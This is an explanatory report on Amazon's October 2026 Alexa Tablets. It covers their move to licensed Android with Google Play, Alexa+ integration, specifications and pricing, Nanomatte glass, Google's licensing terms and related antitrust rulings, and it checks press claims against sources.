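# Amazon's Alexa Tablets: the October 2026 launch of Android tablets with Alexa+, and the change of leadership at Alexa

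## What did Amazon launch in October 2026, and what was new about it?

On 8 October 2026, Amazon announced three tablets, the Alexa Tablet 8, 11 and 12 Pro, which went on sale on 14 October. They run Android, Google's operating system for phones and tablets, and are the first Amazon tablets to come with Google's app store. They also include Alexa+, Amazon's voice assistant rebuilt on generative AI. Prices start at about $230 for the smallest and $500 for the largest, much more than Amazon used to charge for most of its tablets. In *Introducing all-new Amazon Alexa Tablets* (2026), Keith, Amazon's vice president for devices, called the 12 Pro the most advanced tablet the company has ever built. Amazon also released children's versions of the two smaller tablets, with variants for children over three and over six, according to Rao (2026) in *Amazon's latest tablets finally come with the Google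 Play Store*.

On 9 October, the day after the announcement, Amazon confirmed that Daniel Rausch, the vice president in charge of Alexa and Echo speakers, would leave that unit in November and return to the devices and services division in a different role in 2027. On 28 October the company announced five more Alexa devices, all for the home.

Panos Panay, the senior vice president who runs Amazon's hardware and Alexa, told David Pierce of The Verge that the tablets took two and a half years to develop, which puts the start in the spring of 2024. Siegler (2026) quotes the interview at length in *Amazon Comes to Kill the iPad Again*. Reuters had reported on the project in 2025, under its code name, Kittyhawk.

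### The Fire tablets

Amazon has sold tablets since 2011, and until October 2026 it sold them under the name Fire. Most were deliberately cheap. Greg Bensinger of Reuters, in KSL's *Amazon launches first Android tablets, raising prices and incorporating Alexa*, writes that Amazon's strategy was to sell gadgets at or near cost to draw people into its video service, Kindle books, music apps and shop. Amazon could then make money from what owners bought through the tablet. It used cheaper parts, so the screens and batteries were worse than those in Apple's and Samsung's tablets.

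Siegler covered the first Fire tablet in 2010 and 2011, before its release, and predicted that it would not threaten Apple but would be a huge threat to Google. He now thinks he was mostly right. He says Amazon's very low prices and its website, which can sell almost anything, may have ended Google's chances of competing in tablets. He also thinks the Fire tablets were "largely bad", although perhaps fine for children. This is a columnist's harsh verdict, but the complaint about quality matches what Bensinger reports.

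The Fire line continued after the October launch. Earlier in 2026, Amazon had updated the mid-range Fire HD 10 with more memory and priced it at $155, according to Engadget's *Amazon's Fire HD 10 tablet just got a refresh* (2026). In November 2026, Amazon still listed the Fire HD 8, Fire HD 10 and Fire Max 11 alongside the Alexa Tablets in its device overview.

### Android, forks and app stores

Google publishes Android's source code, and anyone may copy it, change it and put the result on a device. Amazon developed its own version, called a fork, for its tablets and named it Fire OS.

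Google allows other parts of the package only on devices it has licensed, and the Fire tablets were not among them. These parts include Google Play, its app store, and Google Play services, background software that many Android apps need for sign-in, maps, notifications and payments. Fire tablet owners got apps from the Amazon Appstore, which had only the apps that developers had chosen to submit there.

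### Alexa and Alexa+

Alexa is the voice assistant that Amazon released in 2014. The user says a wake word, usually "Alexa", and then asks a question or gives an order, such as to play jazz or add batteries to a shopping list. According to Amazon's *Alexa and Alexa Device FAQs*, the device sends a recording of the request to Amazon's cloud, which processes it and returns a response. Engadget's *Amazon's Alexa+ AI assistant is now free* notes that users had to know certain keywords or phrases to get much out of the older Alexa.

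Alexa+ removes most of that burden. It uses large language models, AI systems that are trained on text and can interpret requests and write replies. According to Amazon (2026), some come from its own Nova family and others from the AI company Anthropic. A user can speak in ordinary sentences, keep talking without repeating the wake word, and give Alexa+ a task with several steps, such as finding a restaurant and reserving a table. Amazon unveiled Alexa+ on 26 February 2025. *Amazon unveils its long-awaited AI version of the Alexa voice assistant* (Day and Gurman, 2025) called it the biggest overhaul of the assistant since its introduction.

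Amazon opened Alexa+ to all customers in the United States in February 2026, after about a year in an early-access programme. It costs $19.99 a month, or nothing extra for members of Amazon Prime, which cost $139 a year in the United States when the tablets came out. People with neither subscription can use a limited text chat on the web and in the Alexa app. By July 2026 Canada also had full access and eight more countries had early access, according to an updated version of Amazon's original announcement (Amazon, 2025).

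### Were these Amazon's first Android tablets?

Bensinger reports that the new tablets "for the first time" feature Alexa+ and run on Google's Android. Amazon's earlier tablets ran Fire OS, which he describes as a forked version of Android, so the KSL headline calling the new ones Amazon's first Android tablets is literally wrong. Amazon's *Fire OS Overview*, a technical guide for app developers, also states that "Fire OS is a fork of Android" and that the two share the same foundation. According to the guide, an Android app will most likely run on a Fire device, possibly without any code changes.

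The guide also matches each release of Fire OS to a release of Android: Fire OS 5 to Android 5.1, Fire OS 6 to Android 7.1, Fire OS 7 to Android 9 and Fire OS 8 to Android 11. Brkic (2022), in *Introducing Fire OS 8 for the new Fire 7 tablet*, likewise says that the tablet edition of Fire OS 8 is based on Android 11. Amazon does have an operating system that is not Android, the Linux-based Vega OS. For a television stick that runs Vega, the guide's table lists the Android version as "N/A".

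Fire tablets differed from other Android tablets in the layer of services on top. An app that used Google's software to send notifications, take payments or sign people in had to use Amazon's equivalents on a Fire tablet, or do without. The Alexa Tablets are therefore the first Amazon tablets with licensed Android and Google Play, rather than Amazon's first Android tablets. Rao describes them in almost the same way. Sattelberg (2026), in *Amazon's new Alexa Tablets are an iPad-inspired reboot*, writes of "real Play Store support" after more than a decade without it, and the headline of Bishop (2026), *Amazon unveils Alexa Tablets running Android with Google Play*, also mentions the store.

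Amazon has mostly gone back to the standard version of the system it was already using, but a reader who takes the headline literally will think it has moved its tablets to a different one. The looser wording still has some merit, because most people who buy an Android tablet expect it to have Google's store, and Fire tablets disappointed them. Panay told The Verge that Google Play was "a necessity".

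### Were they the first with Alexa+?

This claim is weaker. The older Alexa had been on Fire tablets for years. Amazon overhauled the Fire HD 10 around it in 2017 (Vanian, *Amazon Just Overhauled Its Fire HD 10 Tablet to Emphasize Alexa*, 2017), and Amazon's *Use Alexa Hands-Free on Your Fire Tablet* lists twelve Fire models that respond to the wake word hands-free. Amazon's own statements from 2025 and 2026 make it fairly clear whether any Fire tablet also got Alexa+.

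When Amazon unveiled Alexa+ in February 2025, it said the assistant would work on "compatible" Fire tablets but didn't list them, as Tom's Guide's *Alexa+ devices* and TechRadar's *Want to try Alexa+?* reported. The tablets needed Fire OS 8 or newer, according to SlashGear's *Is Alexa+ Early Access Available To Everyone With An Alexa Device?*. By October 2025, Amazon listed the Fire HD 8, the Fire HD 8 Plus, the Fire HD 10 and the Fire Max 11 as compatible in the questions and answers on its sales page, *Get Alexa+*. It also said there that a new eligible Fire tablet would come with early access to Alexa+ at setup, and that anyone already in the early access programme would get Alexa+ on all their compatible devices, including Fire tablets. The only restriction it mentioned for these tablets was that Alexa+ did not work in their children's mode.

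In January 2026, Rausch told TechCrunch that 97% of the Alexa devices Amazon had ever shipped could support Alexa+, as Stuff reported. The tablets on Amazon's list of unsupported devices were those running Fire OS 5, 6 or 7, and the Fire 7, its smallest tablet. Amazon's *Compatibility of Alexa+ with Alexa Built-in Devices* still listed the same exclusions in May 2026. Amazon excludes the Fire 7 by name without giving a reason, even though the 2022 model runs Fire OS 8 and so meets the software requirement.

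Amazon's compatibility lists are good evidence that Fire tablets supported Alexa+, because Amazon decides which devices get it. But the evidence comes entirely from Amazon's promises and lists, with no reports from users, so it doesn't show how many people used Alexa+ on a Fire tablet. Amazon did little to advertise the combination. The July 2026 version of its main description of Alexa+ named Echo devices, Fire TV, its music app, the phone app and the web, but not tablets. Bensinger's sentence is true only if it means that no earlier Amazon tablet had both Alexa+ and Google's edition of Android, and that would be true simply because no earlier Amazon tablet had Google's edition of Android.

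### What was new

The clear novelty in the software is Google's licence and the store that comes with it. The change in Alexa+ is one of degree, since Fire tablets had already received it as an upgrade to a system that Amazon had designed around the older assistant. On the Alexa Tablets, Keith writes, it is "built into the core", from a personalised home screen to live sessions in which the user talks without touching the tablet. There is also an on-screen "Ask Alexa" button. Full use of Alexa+ still requires Prime or the separate subscription.

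The hardware is new in a stronger sense, if Panay's account is right. He told his team to start from zero and use no component that Amazon had used before. The 12 Pro is also available with an etched anti-glare screen, which Amazon calls Nanomatte and describes as the first of its kind. Other features have precedents that some launch coverage missed. Bensinger contrasts the new aluminium cases with the plastic of the Fire tablets, but the Fire Max 11 of 2023 already had an aluminium body. That tablet started at $229.99, the same as the Alexa Tablet 8 now, and had an optional magnetic keyboard and stylus. Amazon had already tried a more expensive metal tablet for work and play, but not one with Google's apps, and it had not built a whole line of such tablets.

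### The rest of Amazon's autumn

The tablets were the first part of a wider change to Amazon's devices. On launch day, Panay also previewed a new design language, meaning a common style of shapes, materials and screen layouts across a company's products. More Alexa-branded devices would follow, with details later in the month, as Low reported in *Amazon's Panos Panay teases more Alexa-branded devices and a new design language* (2026).

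Amazon announced the five home devices on 28 October:

- The Echo Show 16 is a smart display with a 16-inch screen, a complete redesign and Amazon's Fire TV software. Its owner can choose between three styles for the home screen.
- The Echo Time is a bedside clock with Alexa+, hundreds of clock faces and no camera.
- The Alexa Photo Frame selects and displays pictures from Amazon's photo storage service.
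- The new Echo Dot, the small speaker, costs $99.99 and can now control lights, locks and thermostats without a separate hub. It also extends the reach of a home's Wi-Fi if the network uses Amazon's eero equipment.
- The Echo Studio with Home Camera is Amazon's best speaker with a camera added, for $249.99, which is $30 more than the version without one. The camera lets Alexa identify things that people hold up to it, such as a cereal box they want to reorder.

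Of these, only the photo frame has Alexa in its product name, and the others keep the Echo brand. Amazon markets all five as Alexa devices, but the renaming has gone further with tablets than with speakers. In the same announcement, *Amazon unveils its newest lineup of Alexa devices*, Amazon (2026) said that hundreds of millions of customers were using "the new Alexa experiences". When it described the February opening, it had reported tens of millions of people in the Alexa+ early-access programme. The two figures may not count the same thing, since "new Alexa experiences" is a looser term than Alexa+ and could include, for example, the shopping assistant on Amazon's website.

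## What is inside the three tablets, and what do they cost?

The three Alexa Tablets look alike, but the two smaller ones have an older, slower processor than the 12 Pro, and only the 12 Pro works with Amazon's new pen and keyboard. Most of the figures in the table come from Rao, from Jonnalagadda's *Amazon just did what Google couldn't do in 15 years* (2026), and from Brecher's German news article *Amazon Alexa Tablet 8 bietet kompakten Aluminium-Unibody und 14h Laufzeit für 229€*.

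| | Alexa Tablet 8 | Alexa Tablet 11 | Alexa Tablet 12 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screen size | 8.7 inches | 11 inches | 12 inches |
| Resolution in pixels | 1,340 × 800 | 2,560 × 1,600 | 2,800 × 1,840 |
| Screen refreshes per second | 60 | 90 | 120 |
| Processor | MediaTek Kompanio 540 | MediaTek Kompanio 540 | MediaTek Dimensity 8400 |
| Memory | 4 GB | 8 GB | 8 or 16 GB |
| Storage | 64 or 128 GB | 64 or 128 GB | 128 or 256 GB |
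| Battery | 4,600 mAh | 6,500 mAh | 9,000 mAh |
| Video playback per charge (Amazon's figure) | 14 hours | 15 hours | 16 hours |
| Charging | 18 watts | 18 watts | 27 watts |
| Weight | 329 g | – | 555 g |
| Lock-screen advertising | Yes, $20 to remove | Yes, $20 to remove | No |
| Starting price | $229.99 | $329.99 | $499.99 |

Launch reports disagree on two of these figures. Tim (2026), in *Amazon Alexa Tablets*, gives the 12 Pro's resolution as 2,880 × 1,920 pixels. That would mean almost 290 pixels per inch, but Amazon advertises 280, which fits the resolution in the table. Rao lists the Tablet 8 with 4 or 8 GB of memory, but Tim and Brecher list only 4 GB. The price list in Hüber's German review, *Amazon Alexa Tablet 12 Pro im Test*, also gives only 4 GB, for both storage sizes.

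### What the differences mean in use

The Tablet 8 has the least sharp screen of the three, although Amazon describes them all as high-resolution. It has about 180 pixels per inch, compared with roughly 275 on the Tablet 11 and 280 on the 12 Pro, so small text will look coarser. The higher refresh rates on the two larger tablets make scrolling smoother. The 12 Pro's screen is squarer, close to 3:2, which suits documents and book pages better than films.

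Tim's specifications list an "8-core CPU" for all three tablets, but the types of core differ. Cores are the parts of a processor that work in parallel. MediaTek's Kompanio 540 has two fast Arm Cortex-A78 cores and six small Cortex-A55 cores that save power on light work. Its Dimensity 8400 has eight of Arm's newer Cortex-A725 cores, the fastest running at up to 3.25 GHz, according to Brecher in *Amazon Alexa Tablet 12 Pro startet für 499€*. The Dimensity is also made with a 4-nanometre process rather than the Kompanio's 6-nanometre one, which usually means more computing for the same battery power.

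Jonnalagadda calls the Kompanio's cores "ancient" but thinks the chip is adequate for browsing and video. The gap should matter when several cores are heavily loaded at once, as in a demanding 3D game or with several apps open side by side.

Memory, which holds whatever the user has open, has a similar effect. With only 4 GB, the Tablet 8 will have to close background apps sooner, and they must reload when the user goes back to them. The Tablet 11 costs $100 more than the Tablet 8 and has a much better screen, twice the memory and a larger battery, but it runs on the same chip.

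The 12 Pro's battery has nearly twice the capacity of the Tablet 8's, but by Amazon's figures it plays video for only two hours longer, mainly because a larger screen takes more power to light. The Tablet 11 should be the slowest of the three to charge, since it has about 40% more battery capacity than the Tablet 8 and the same 18-watt charging limit.

The 12 Pro has no headphone socket and no microSD slot, according to *Amazon Alexa Tablet 12 Pro* (Salma, 2026), so buyers also have to decide how much storage they need when they buy it. The 2023 Fire Max 11 took microSD cards of up to 1 TB, according to the product page of a reseller, LTT Partners.

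### How Nanomatte glass works

Smooth glass causes glare because it acts as a weak mirror. A window behind the user appears on the screen as a sharp, bright shape. A rough surface scatters that reflection into a faint haze. According to Keith, conventional matte screens are roughened by sandblasting, which leaves a surface that scatters light unevenly.

That unevenness harms the picture, because light from the screen passes through the same rough surface. Sandblasting leaves pits of different sizes in random places, so the glass over one pixel bends light differently from the glass over the next. Letters look less sharp, and a plain white page can look grainy.

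Amazon and the glassmaker Corning instead use photolithography, the technique with which chip makers print circuits. Keith gives only an outline of their version. In general, photolithography goes like this:

1. The manufacturer covers the glass with a light-sensitive coating.
2. Light shines through a mask, which is a kind of stencil, and changes the coating wherever it lands.
3. A chemical washes away part of the coating, leaving bare glass in the pattern of the mask.
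4. An acid or another etching agent eats into the bare glass, while the remaining coating protects the rest.
5. The manufacturer strips off the coating. The texture stays behind in the glass itself.

Rao calls Nanomatte a coating, but on Amazon's description it is part of the glass.

A mask lets Amazon decide where each pit goes. A pixel on the 12 Pro is about 0.09 mm wide, roughly the thickness of a sheet of paper, and contains smaller red, green and blue sub-pixels. Keith says the texture lines up with the pixels and that the etching is precise at the scale of the sub-pixels. If every pixel sits under the same pattern, the glass affects each pixel's light in the same way, so neighbouring pixels keep their relative brightness and colour. Text should then stay sharp while the surface still breaks up reflections.

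The reasoning is plausible, but Keith compares Nanomatte only with sandblasted glass, which is easy to improve on. Rao likens it to the anti-glare screens on some iPad Pros, and Hüber mentions Huawei's PaperMatte tablets, so Amazon's claim to a "first-of-its-kind" screen depends on the alignment with the pixels. Matte glass in general also spreads some of the room's light across the picture, which makes blacks look greyer, and alignment cannot prevent this.

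Keith correctly described the glass as unique to the 12 Pro, but less than three weeks later Amazon announced the Echo Show 16 with the same kind of screen (Moon, 2026, *Amazon adds a glare-reducing nanomatte display to its new Echo Show 16*).

### Reading, writing and typing

When someone opens a book in the Kindle app, the tablet switches to a reading mode. It silences notifications, reduces blue light and applies one of three page themes: a slightly warm one that keeps natural colours, a softer paper tone or pure greyscale. The reader can also adjust the strength of the monochrome effect, according to Jonnalagadda.

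The greyscale theme imitates a Kindle e-reader, but the screen is an ordinary LCD with a backlight that stays on even when the page is grey. Most Kindles use E Ink, which reflects the light of the room and needs power mainly when the page changes. Amazon promises up to 20 hours of reading per charge, while an E Ink Kindle lasts for weeks. Comparing the 20 hours with the 16 hours of video on the 12 Pro doesn't show how much battery the reading mode saves, because showing a still page takes less power than playing a film even without that mode.

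The tablets are also heavier than a Kindle. In *Alexa Tablet 12 Pro Review*, de Looper (2026) put the 12 Pro at roughly 550 grams and a Kindle Paperwhite at about 200, and found the weight noticeable when reading in bed for a long time. The Tablet 8 is closer to a Kindle at 329 grams, but it has the least sharp screen of the three.

Amazon sells two accessories for the 12 Pro, neither of which works with the smaller models:

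- The Pro Pen costs $89.99. It registers 4,096 levels of pressure and the angle at which the user holds it, so a drawing app can vary the line. It attaches magnetically to the edge of the tablet and charges there without a cable. Readers can write notes in Kindle books with it, and the notes sync to the Kindle Scribe, Amazon's e-reader with a pen. Keith says the Nanomatte texture adds some friction, so that writing feels more like pen on paper.
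- The Pro Keyboard costs $149.99 and has a trackpad. It also attaches with magnets, and the user doesn't have to pair it over Bluetooth.

Together they add $239.98, almost half the price of the basic 12 Pro.

### The top price

News reports gave two different figures for the most expensive tablet. Bensinger's Reuters story, as KSL published it, put the maximum at $550 and described the tablet at that price as the top model, with 128 GB. But there are three versions of the 12 Pro, and both Rao and Tom's Guide's *The Alexa Tablet 12 Pro has strong Alexa+ integration* list one that costs considerably more:

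| Version of the 12 Pro | Memory | Storage | US price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard glass | 8 GB | 128 GB | $499.99 |
| Nanomatte glass | 8 GB | 128 GB | $549.99 |
| Nanomatte glass | 16 GB | 256 GB | $679.99 |

The top price is therefore $679.99, and the $550 that Reuters reported is the price of the middle version. Amazon doesn't sell the larger memory and storage with standard glass, so anyone who needs 256 GB has to pay for Nanomatte as well.

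In Germany, the smaller tablets cost €50 more with 128 GB of storage than with 64 GB, according to Hüber's price list. The difference seems to be $50 in the US, since *Alexa... What's Up with Amazon's New Tablets* (Anthony, 2026) gives a range of $229.99 to $279.99 for the Tablet 8. The children's versions start at the same prices as the ordinary Tablet 8 and 11. They have 64 GB of storage and include a year of Amazon Kids+, a subscription service for children aged 3 to 12.

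### Advertising on the lock screen

The Tablet 8 and Tablet 11 show advertisements on the lock screen unless the owner pays a one-time fee of $20, up from $15 on Fire tablets. The fee brings their starting prices to $249.99 and $349.99. Brecher adds that the cheapest Tablet 8 also shows advertisements on its screensaver. The 12 Pro has no lock-screen advertising in any version. A complaint in *4 Big Problems Users Are Already Having With The New Amazon Alexa* (Hawkins, 2026) is that the advertisements replace family photos or a favourite wallpaper.

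An Amazon spokesperson told Reuters that the ads help users discover things that interest them and that the income helps pay for other innovations. The $20 is small compared with the cost of the assistant.

### What a tablet costs over three years

Over three years, Alexa+ alone costs about $720 at $19.99 a month, and Prime costs $417 at $139 a year. The table adds these costs to the price of a basic 12 Pro with both accessories and, for comparison, to the price of the cheapest Tablet 8 without advertising. The totals are based on unchanged subscription prices and exclude sales tax.

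| | 12 Pro with pen and keyboard | Tablet 8 without advertising |
|---|---|---|
| Tablet | $499.99 | $229.99 |
| Fee to remove advertising | $0 | $20.00 |
| Pen and keyboard | $239.98 | – |
| **Hardware total** | **$739.97** | **$249.99** |
| With three years of Alexa+ alone | $1,459.61 | $969.63 |
| With three years of Prime | $1,156.97 | $666.99 |

For a customer who buys Alexa+ without Prime, the assistant costs nearly as much as the 12 Pro and both accessories, and almost three times as much as the Tablet 8. Few people have a reason to buy it that way, because a year of Prime costs less than seven months of Alexa+ and includes the assistant along with video, delivery and other benefits. People who already have Prime pay only the hardware total on top of their membership. The $679.99 version of the 12 Pro adds $180 to each of that tablet's totals.

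### Compared with Fire tablets, the iPad and Samsung

The Fire HD 10 was Amazon's mid-range tablet, below the Fire Max 11. Bensinger calls it Amazon's recent top-of-the-line tablet and compares its price, upwards of $180, with the new maximum of $550, which makes the maximum price appear to have tripled.

The Fire Max 11 is also the closest match for the Alexa Tablet 11, because both have an 11-inch screen, an aluminium body and 64 GB of storage in the basic version. The older tablet had 4 GB of memory, according to a copy of Amazon's 2023 announcement on TechPowerUp. The Alexa Tablet 11 has twice that and costs $100 (43%) more than the Fire Max 11's starting price of $229.99. The change is harder on people who bought Fire tablets because they were cheap. The refreshed Fire HD 10 cost $155 in 2026, less than half the price of an Alexa Tablet 11. Even the cheapest Alexa Tablet costs about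 $75 more than the Fire HD 10 and has a smaller screen.

Bensinger compares the $550 Alexa Tablet 12 Pro, which has 128 GB and Nanomatte glass, to a $450 iPad and a $550 Samsung Galaxy tablet, but doesn't name the rival models or give their storage. The iPad comparison is probably fair on storage, because Apple's basic iPad has come with at least 128 GB since 2025. With standard glass, the 12 Pro costs $50 more than the iPad and has a larger screen. A Tablet 11 with 128 GB would cost about $380 if Amazon adds the same $50 as on the Tablet 8, or $400 without advertising, which is still $50 less than the iPad. The Samsung comparison is less useful because Galaxy tablets sell at many prices, but the Nanomatte 12 Pro does cost as much as one of them, whereas Fire tablets used to cost far less.

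## What changes when Amazon's tablets run Android with Google Play?

An Alexa Tablet can run the same apps as an Android tablet from Samsung or Lenovo. To offer those apps, Amazon has put software from Google, a rival, on its tablets. The two companies have not disclosed their terms.

### Why so many apps need Google

Android's open-source code starts the device, draws windows, responds to touch and runs apps. Google Mobile Services is a layer on top of this code that requires a licence. It contains Google Play, Google Play services and Google's own apps, such as Gmail and Chrome. Google does not publish the source code for this layer.

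Developers can write apps using only Android's open-source code, but many also use Play services because it offers ready-made solutions to problems that nearly every app has. Google also updates Play services without waiting for the manufacturer, so developers can rely on much the same functions on old and new devices.

Suppose a developer has written a chat app for sports clubs and uses Google for sign-in and notifications. On an Alexa Tablet it works like this:

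1. A club member installs the app from Google Play and taps the button to sign in with Google. The app passes the request to Play services, which already has the member's Google account.
2. Google issues a token, a piece of signed data that proves who the member is. The app sends the token to the club's server, which lets the member in.
3. The app asks Play services for a notification address, which identifies this app on this tablet, and sends that to the server too.
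4. When someone posts a message, the server sends it to Google with the address. Google forwards it over a connection that Play services keeps open for all the apps on the tablet, and the notification appears.

The steps are the same on a Samsung tablet, so the developer changes nothing.

On a Fire tablet, the app's screens and text boxes would probably work, since they use the open-source layer. But when the member tries to sign in, the app looks for Play services, which the tablet doesn't have. Depending on how the developer wrote the app, the member sees an error message, the button does nothing, or the app closes. A member who signed in with a password instead would still receive no notifications, because the app couldn't get an address for receiving them.

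To fix this, the developer has to add another way to sign in, switch to Amazon's notification service, make the club's server send every message by two routes, test the new version, and submit it to Amazon's store. Amazon could therefore truthfully tell developers that most Android apps would run on Fire devices, even though many of the apps owners wanted were missing.

In the launch story on KSL, Bensinger writes that developers disdained Amazon's store because it meant making a third version of an app, after those for Google and Apple. Jitesh Ubrani, who follows the tablet market at the research firm IDC, made a similar point in Reuters' *Amazon looks to ditch homegrown software for Android in Fire tablet revamp*, noting that most apps are now free, which makes the extra work harder to justify. Some Fire owners got around the problem by installing Google's store themselves, without support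 from Amazon or Google.

### The Fire Max 11

The 2023 Fire Max 11 is a good test of how much the software mattered, because Amazon had improved almost everything else. Expert Reviews' *Amazon Fire Max 11 review* praised its aluminium frame and found its screen the brightest of any Fire tablet the site had tested. The battery lasted almost 20 hours in a video test, compared with the 14 Amazon promised. In a single-core processor test, the tablet beat its nearest rival by more than 80%.

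The reviewer still concluded that it offered a worse experience than other tablets at a similar price, and blamed Fire OS. Many apps were missing, including Chrome, Gmail, Google Drive, WhatsApp and Slack, and the only major browser was Amazon's Silk. Microsoft's Office and Teams were available, but that did little for people who used Google's equivalents. The home screen also had no widgets, floating windows or dock for launching apps, and Silk couldn't open two windows side by side.

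A licence from Google would have solved most of the app problem, but not the tablets' other limitations. Widgets, for example, have long been part of Android's open-source code, so Amazon could have offered them without Google's permission. Some of the improvement on the Alexa Tablets therefore comes from Amazon's decision to interfere less with Android. According to *Nach 15 Jahren* (Nicolas, 2026), Amazon does not intend to remove regular Android functions from the new tablets, and owners can use Chrome. Keith describes opening several apps side by side on the 12 Pro and resizing their windows, though how good Android apps look on a large screen depends on their developers.

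Jonnalagadda calls the Android 16 on these tablets "standard Android", which is fair for apps but slightly generous overall, because the home screen is Amazon's own. *Amazon Alexa Tablets 12 Pro, 11 und 8 mit Google Play Store* (SecurityDog, 2026) reports that it has a panel with the time, weather, photos and recommendations, an Alexa search bar, and a page of suggested films, books and games a swipe away.

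Expert Reviews also argued that buyers could forgive Fire OS on a cheap tablet, but that the Fire Max 11 cost enough for people to compare it with more capable ones. This helps explain why Amazon changed course. Amazon had a similar problem with its 2014 Fire Phone, which failed partly because it relied on Fire OS and partly because of its high price, according to Reuters. Amazon wrote off $170 million.

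### Kittyhawk

The public first heard of the new tablets in August 2025, when Reuters reported on an Amazon project called Kittyhawk. Six anonymous sources told Reuters that Amazon planned to release a more expensive Android tablet as early as 2026, but could still delay or cancel the project. Amazon declined to comment.

The news was a surprise because Amazon had spent years developing Vega OS to reduce its dependence on Google's system, as Android Authority's *Amazon could shake up the tablet market with a higher-end model* (2025) pointed out.

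| | What Reuters reported in August 2025 | What Amazon launched in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | As soon as 2026 | October 2026 |
| Models | One higher-end tablet to begin with | Three tablets and children's versions of two |
| Price | About $400 under discussion | $229.99 to $679.99 |
| Android | Open-source version, with no need to coordinate with Google | Google's licensed version, with Google Play |
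| Vega OS | Planned for some cheaper tablets | On none of the new tablets |

Reuters was right about the timing and the move to more expensive hardware. Only one of its six sources gave the $400 price, and no Alexa Tablet starts at that price. The Tablet 11 starts at $330 and the 12 Pro at $500.

The description of the software was less accurate, and it was odd even at the time. Fire OS already used Android's open-source code, so a new tablet that used the same code without an arrangement with Google would also have lacked Google Play, though its software might have been less heavily modified. Yet the sources expected the tablet to appeal to people who wanted compatibility with other Android devices, which is hard to offer without Google's services.

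The sources may have known that Amazon was abandoning Fire OS but misunderstood what would replace it. Or Amazon may have changed its plan after August 2025, though by then, according to Panay, the tablets had been in development for more than a year. Panay's statement that Google Play was a necessity would favour the first explanation if Amazon had believed this from the start, but Amazon could just as well have reached that conclusion later.

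### Amazon's reasons

Panay told Bloomberg that the Fire line "wasn't giving customers what they were asking for", as quoted in TechSpot's *Amazon's new Alexa tablets ditch Fire OS for regular Android*. According to Nicolas, Amazon says people now do more with tablets because of larger screens, cloud services, AI apps and multitasking, and that a line for watching, reading and light tasks was too narrow for the customers Amazon wants.

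This is believable, and it fits what reviewers and developers had complained about for years. It doesn't explain why Amazon acted only now, since customers had wanted Google's apps since the first Fire tablet. The most likely reason is the move to higher prices, because low prices had been the best excuse for the old software. In the interview that Siegler quotes, Panay ranked Android as only the second most important thing about the tablets, after the hardware.

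Reuters also saw a broader change at Amazon, which had historically preferred to develop its own software or buy the firm that made it, but had recently become more willing to depend on other companies. The main example was Amazon's investment in Anthropic.

### What Amazon gives up and what Google gains

Fire tablets came with only Amazon's app store, so Amazon could take a share of what owners spent on apps. Most Alexa Tablet owners will presumably use Google Play instead, and Google will take a share of what they spend there. Google Play also gives owners easier access to Google's own books and films, which compete with the Kindle and Prime Video services that Amazon designed its Fire tablets to promote.

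Amazon also loses some freedom to change the operating system, because Google licenses its apps only for devices that pass its compatibility tests. These tests check that the manufacturer hasn't altered Android in ways that would break other companies' apps.

The change also affects which accounts owners need. In *Amazon Alexa Tablet 12 Pro: Ist der Neustart der Tablets gelungen?*, Oliver Schwuchow (2026) of the German site mobiFlip found that the tablet required a Google account but not an Amazon one. The Google requirement may be less strict than he suggests, because owners of most Android devices can skip the account if they do without the Play Store.

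Google gains users for its store and services on hardware it didn't have to design or sell. This helps Google because its own tablets have done badly. It has discontinued the Pixel Tablet without releasing a successor, as Jonnalagadda recounts in a history of Google's failures in this market. The best-known fork of Android also disappears from new tablets. The benefit to Google is limited by how many tablets Amazon sells, and the new ones are much more expensive than those that made the Fire line popular.

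Amazon keeps the parts of the tablets that matter most to its shop. It controls the home screen, preinstalls its own apps, shows its advertisements on the lock screens of the two smaller models and makes Alexa easy to open. If the Appstore earned little on tablets, which is plausible given how few developers cared for it, Amazon may have given up a small income in exchange for tablets it can sell at a higher price, though this is a guess without figures for the store.

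### Google's conditions

Google has traditionally licensed its apps as a bundle. A manufacturer that wanted Google Play had to install other Google apps, including Search and Chrome, and pass the compatibility tests. It also had to promise not to sell any device with an incompatible fork of Android, so a manufacturer that put such a fork on a single tablet risked losing Google Play on every phone it made.

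In July 2018, the European Commission ruled that several of these practices were illegal and fined Google €4.34 billion. As one example, the Commission said it had found evidence that Google's conditions had prevented several large manufacturers from developing and selling devices with Amazon's Fire OS. In 2022, the EU's General Court upheld most of the decision and reduced the fine to €4.125 billion.

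Google changed its terms in Europe in October 2018. Manufacturers that sold phones and tablets with Google's apps could now also sell devices there that ran modified versions of Android (forks), and they could pay to license Google Play without Search and Chrome. The change came too late to help Fire OS much as a system for other companies' tablets.

Under the old promise, as the Commission described it, a company couldn't sell forked devices alongside licensed ones. That would have been a serious obstacle for Amazon, which was still selling Fire tablets when it introduced the Alexa Tablets and has also used Fire OS on most of its Fire TV devices. Google must therefore have dropped or relaxed that condition for Amazon, at least for a time and for some kinds of device. Outsiders can't tell which, or whether Amazon pays for the licence, receives a share of Google's revenue or agreed to anything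 about the placement of Google's apps.

A US court has since limited what Google can demand from manufacturers. In August 2024, Judge Amit Mehta found that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in internet search. His September 2025 remedies decision let Google keep Android and Chrome, but barred it from requiring manufacturers to install Search, Chrome, Google Assistant or the Gemini app, its AI assistant and a direct competitor to Alexa+, to get a Play Store licence. Google also may not forbid manufacturers to offer rival AI products. It may still pay to have Gemini preinstalled on a device, as long as the deal isn't exclusive. Google has appealed.

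The timing suggests that Mehta's ruling may have influenced Amazon, though there is no direct evidence that it did, and Amazon had been working on the tablets since 2024. The ruling came only weeks after Reuters described a tablet that would avoid dealing with Google. It removed the risk that Google Play would come with a competing assistant, which Amazon would have had good reason to fear.

### Alexa, Gemini and the default

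Amazon told Nicolas that Alexa is the tablet's default assistant at setup, but that the owner can change this. Owners can also use other AI assistants. Gemini is available as an Android app, so they should be able to install it from Google Play.

Whether the tablet comes with Gemini preinstalled is unconfirmed. Keith names YouTube, Netflix, Gmail and Google Docs as examples of Play Store apps, and Kindle, Prime Video and other Amazon apps as built in. Gemini is in neither group, but this is weak evidence that it isn't preinstalled, because a company has little reason to advertise a competitor's assistant when announcing its own. Under the American ruling, Google can't require Amazon to include Gemini in the US, but Amazon could have agreed to include it.

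Choosing another default assistant probably won't remove Alexa from view, because Android's setting determines which assistant the system shortcut opens, while the Alexa search bar is part of Amazon's home screen. After using the 12 Pro for several days, Schwuchow wrote that the tablet promotes Alexa+ somewhat, but that nobody has to use it.

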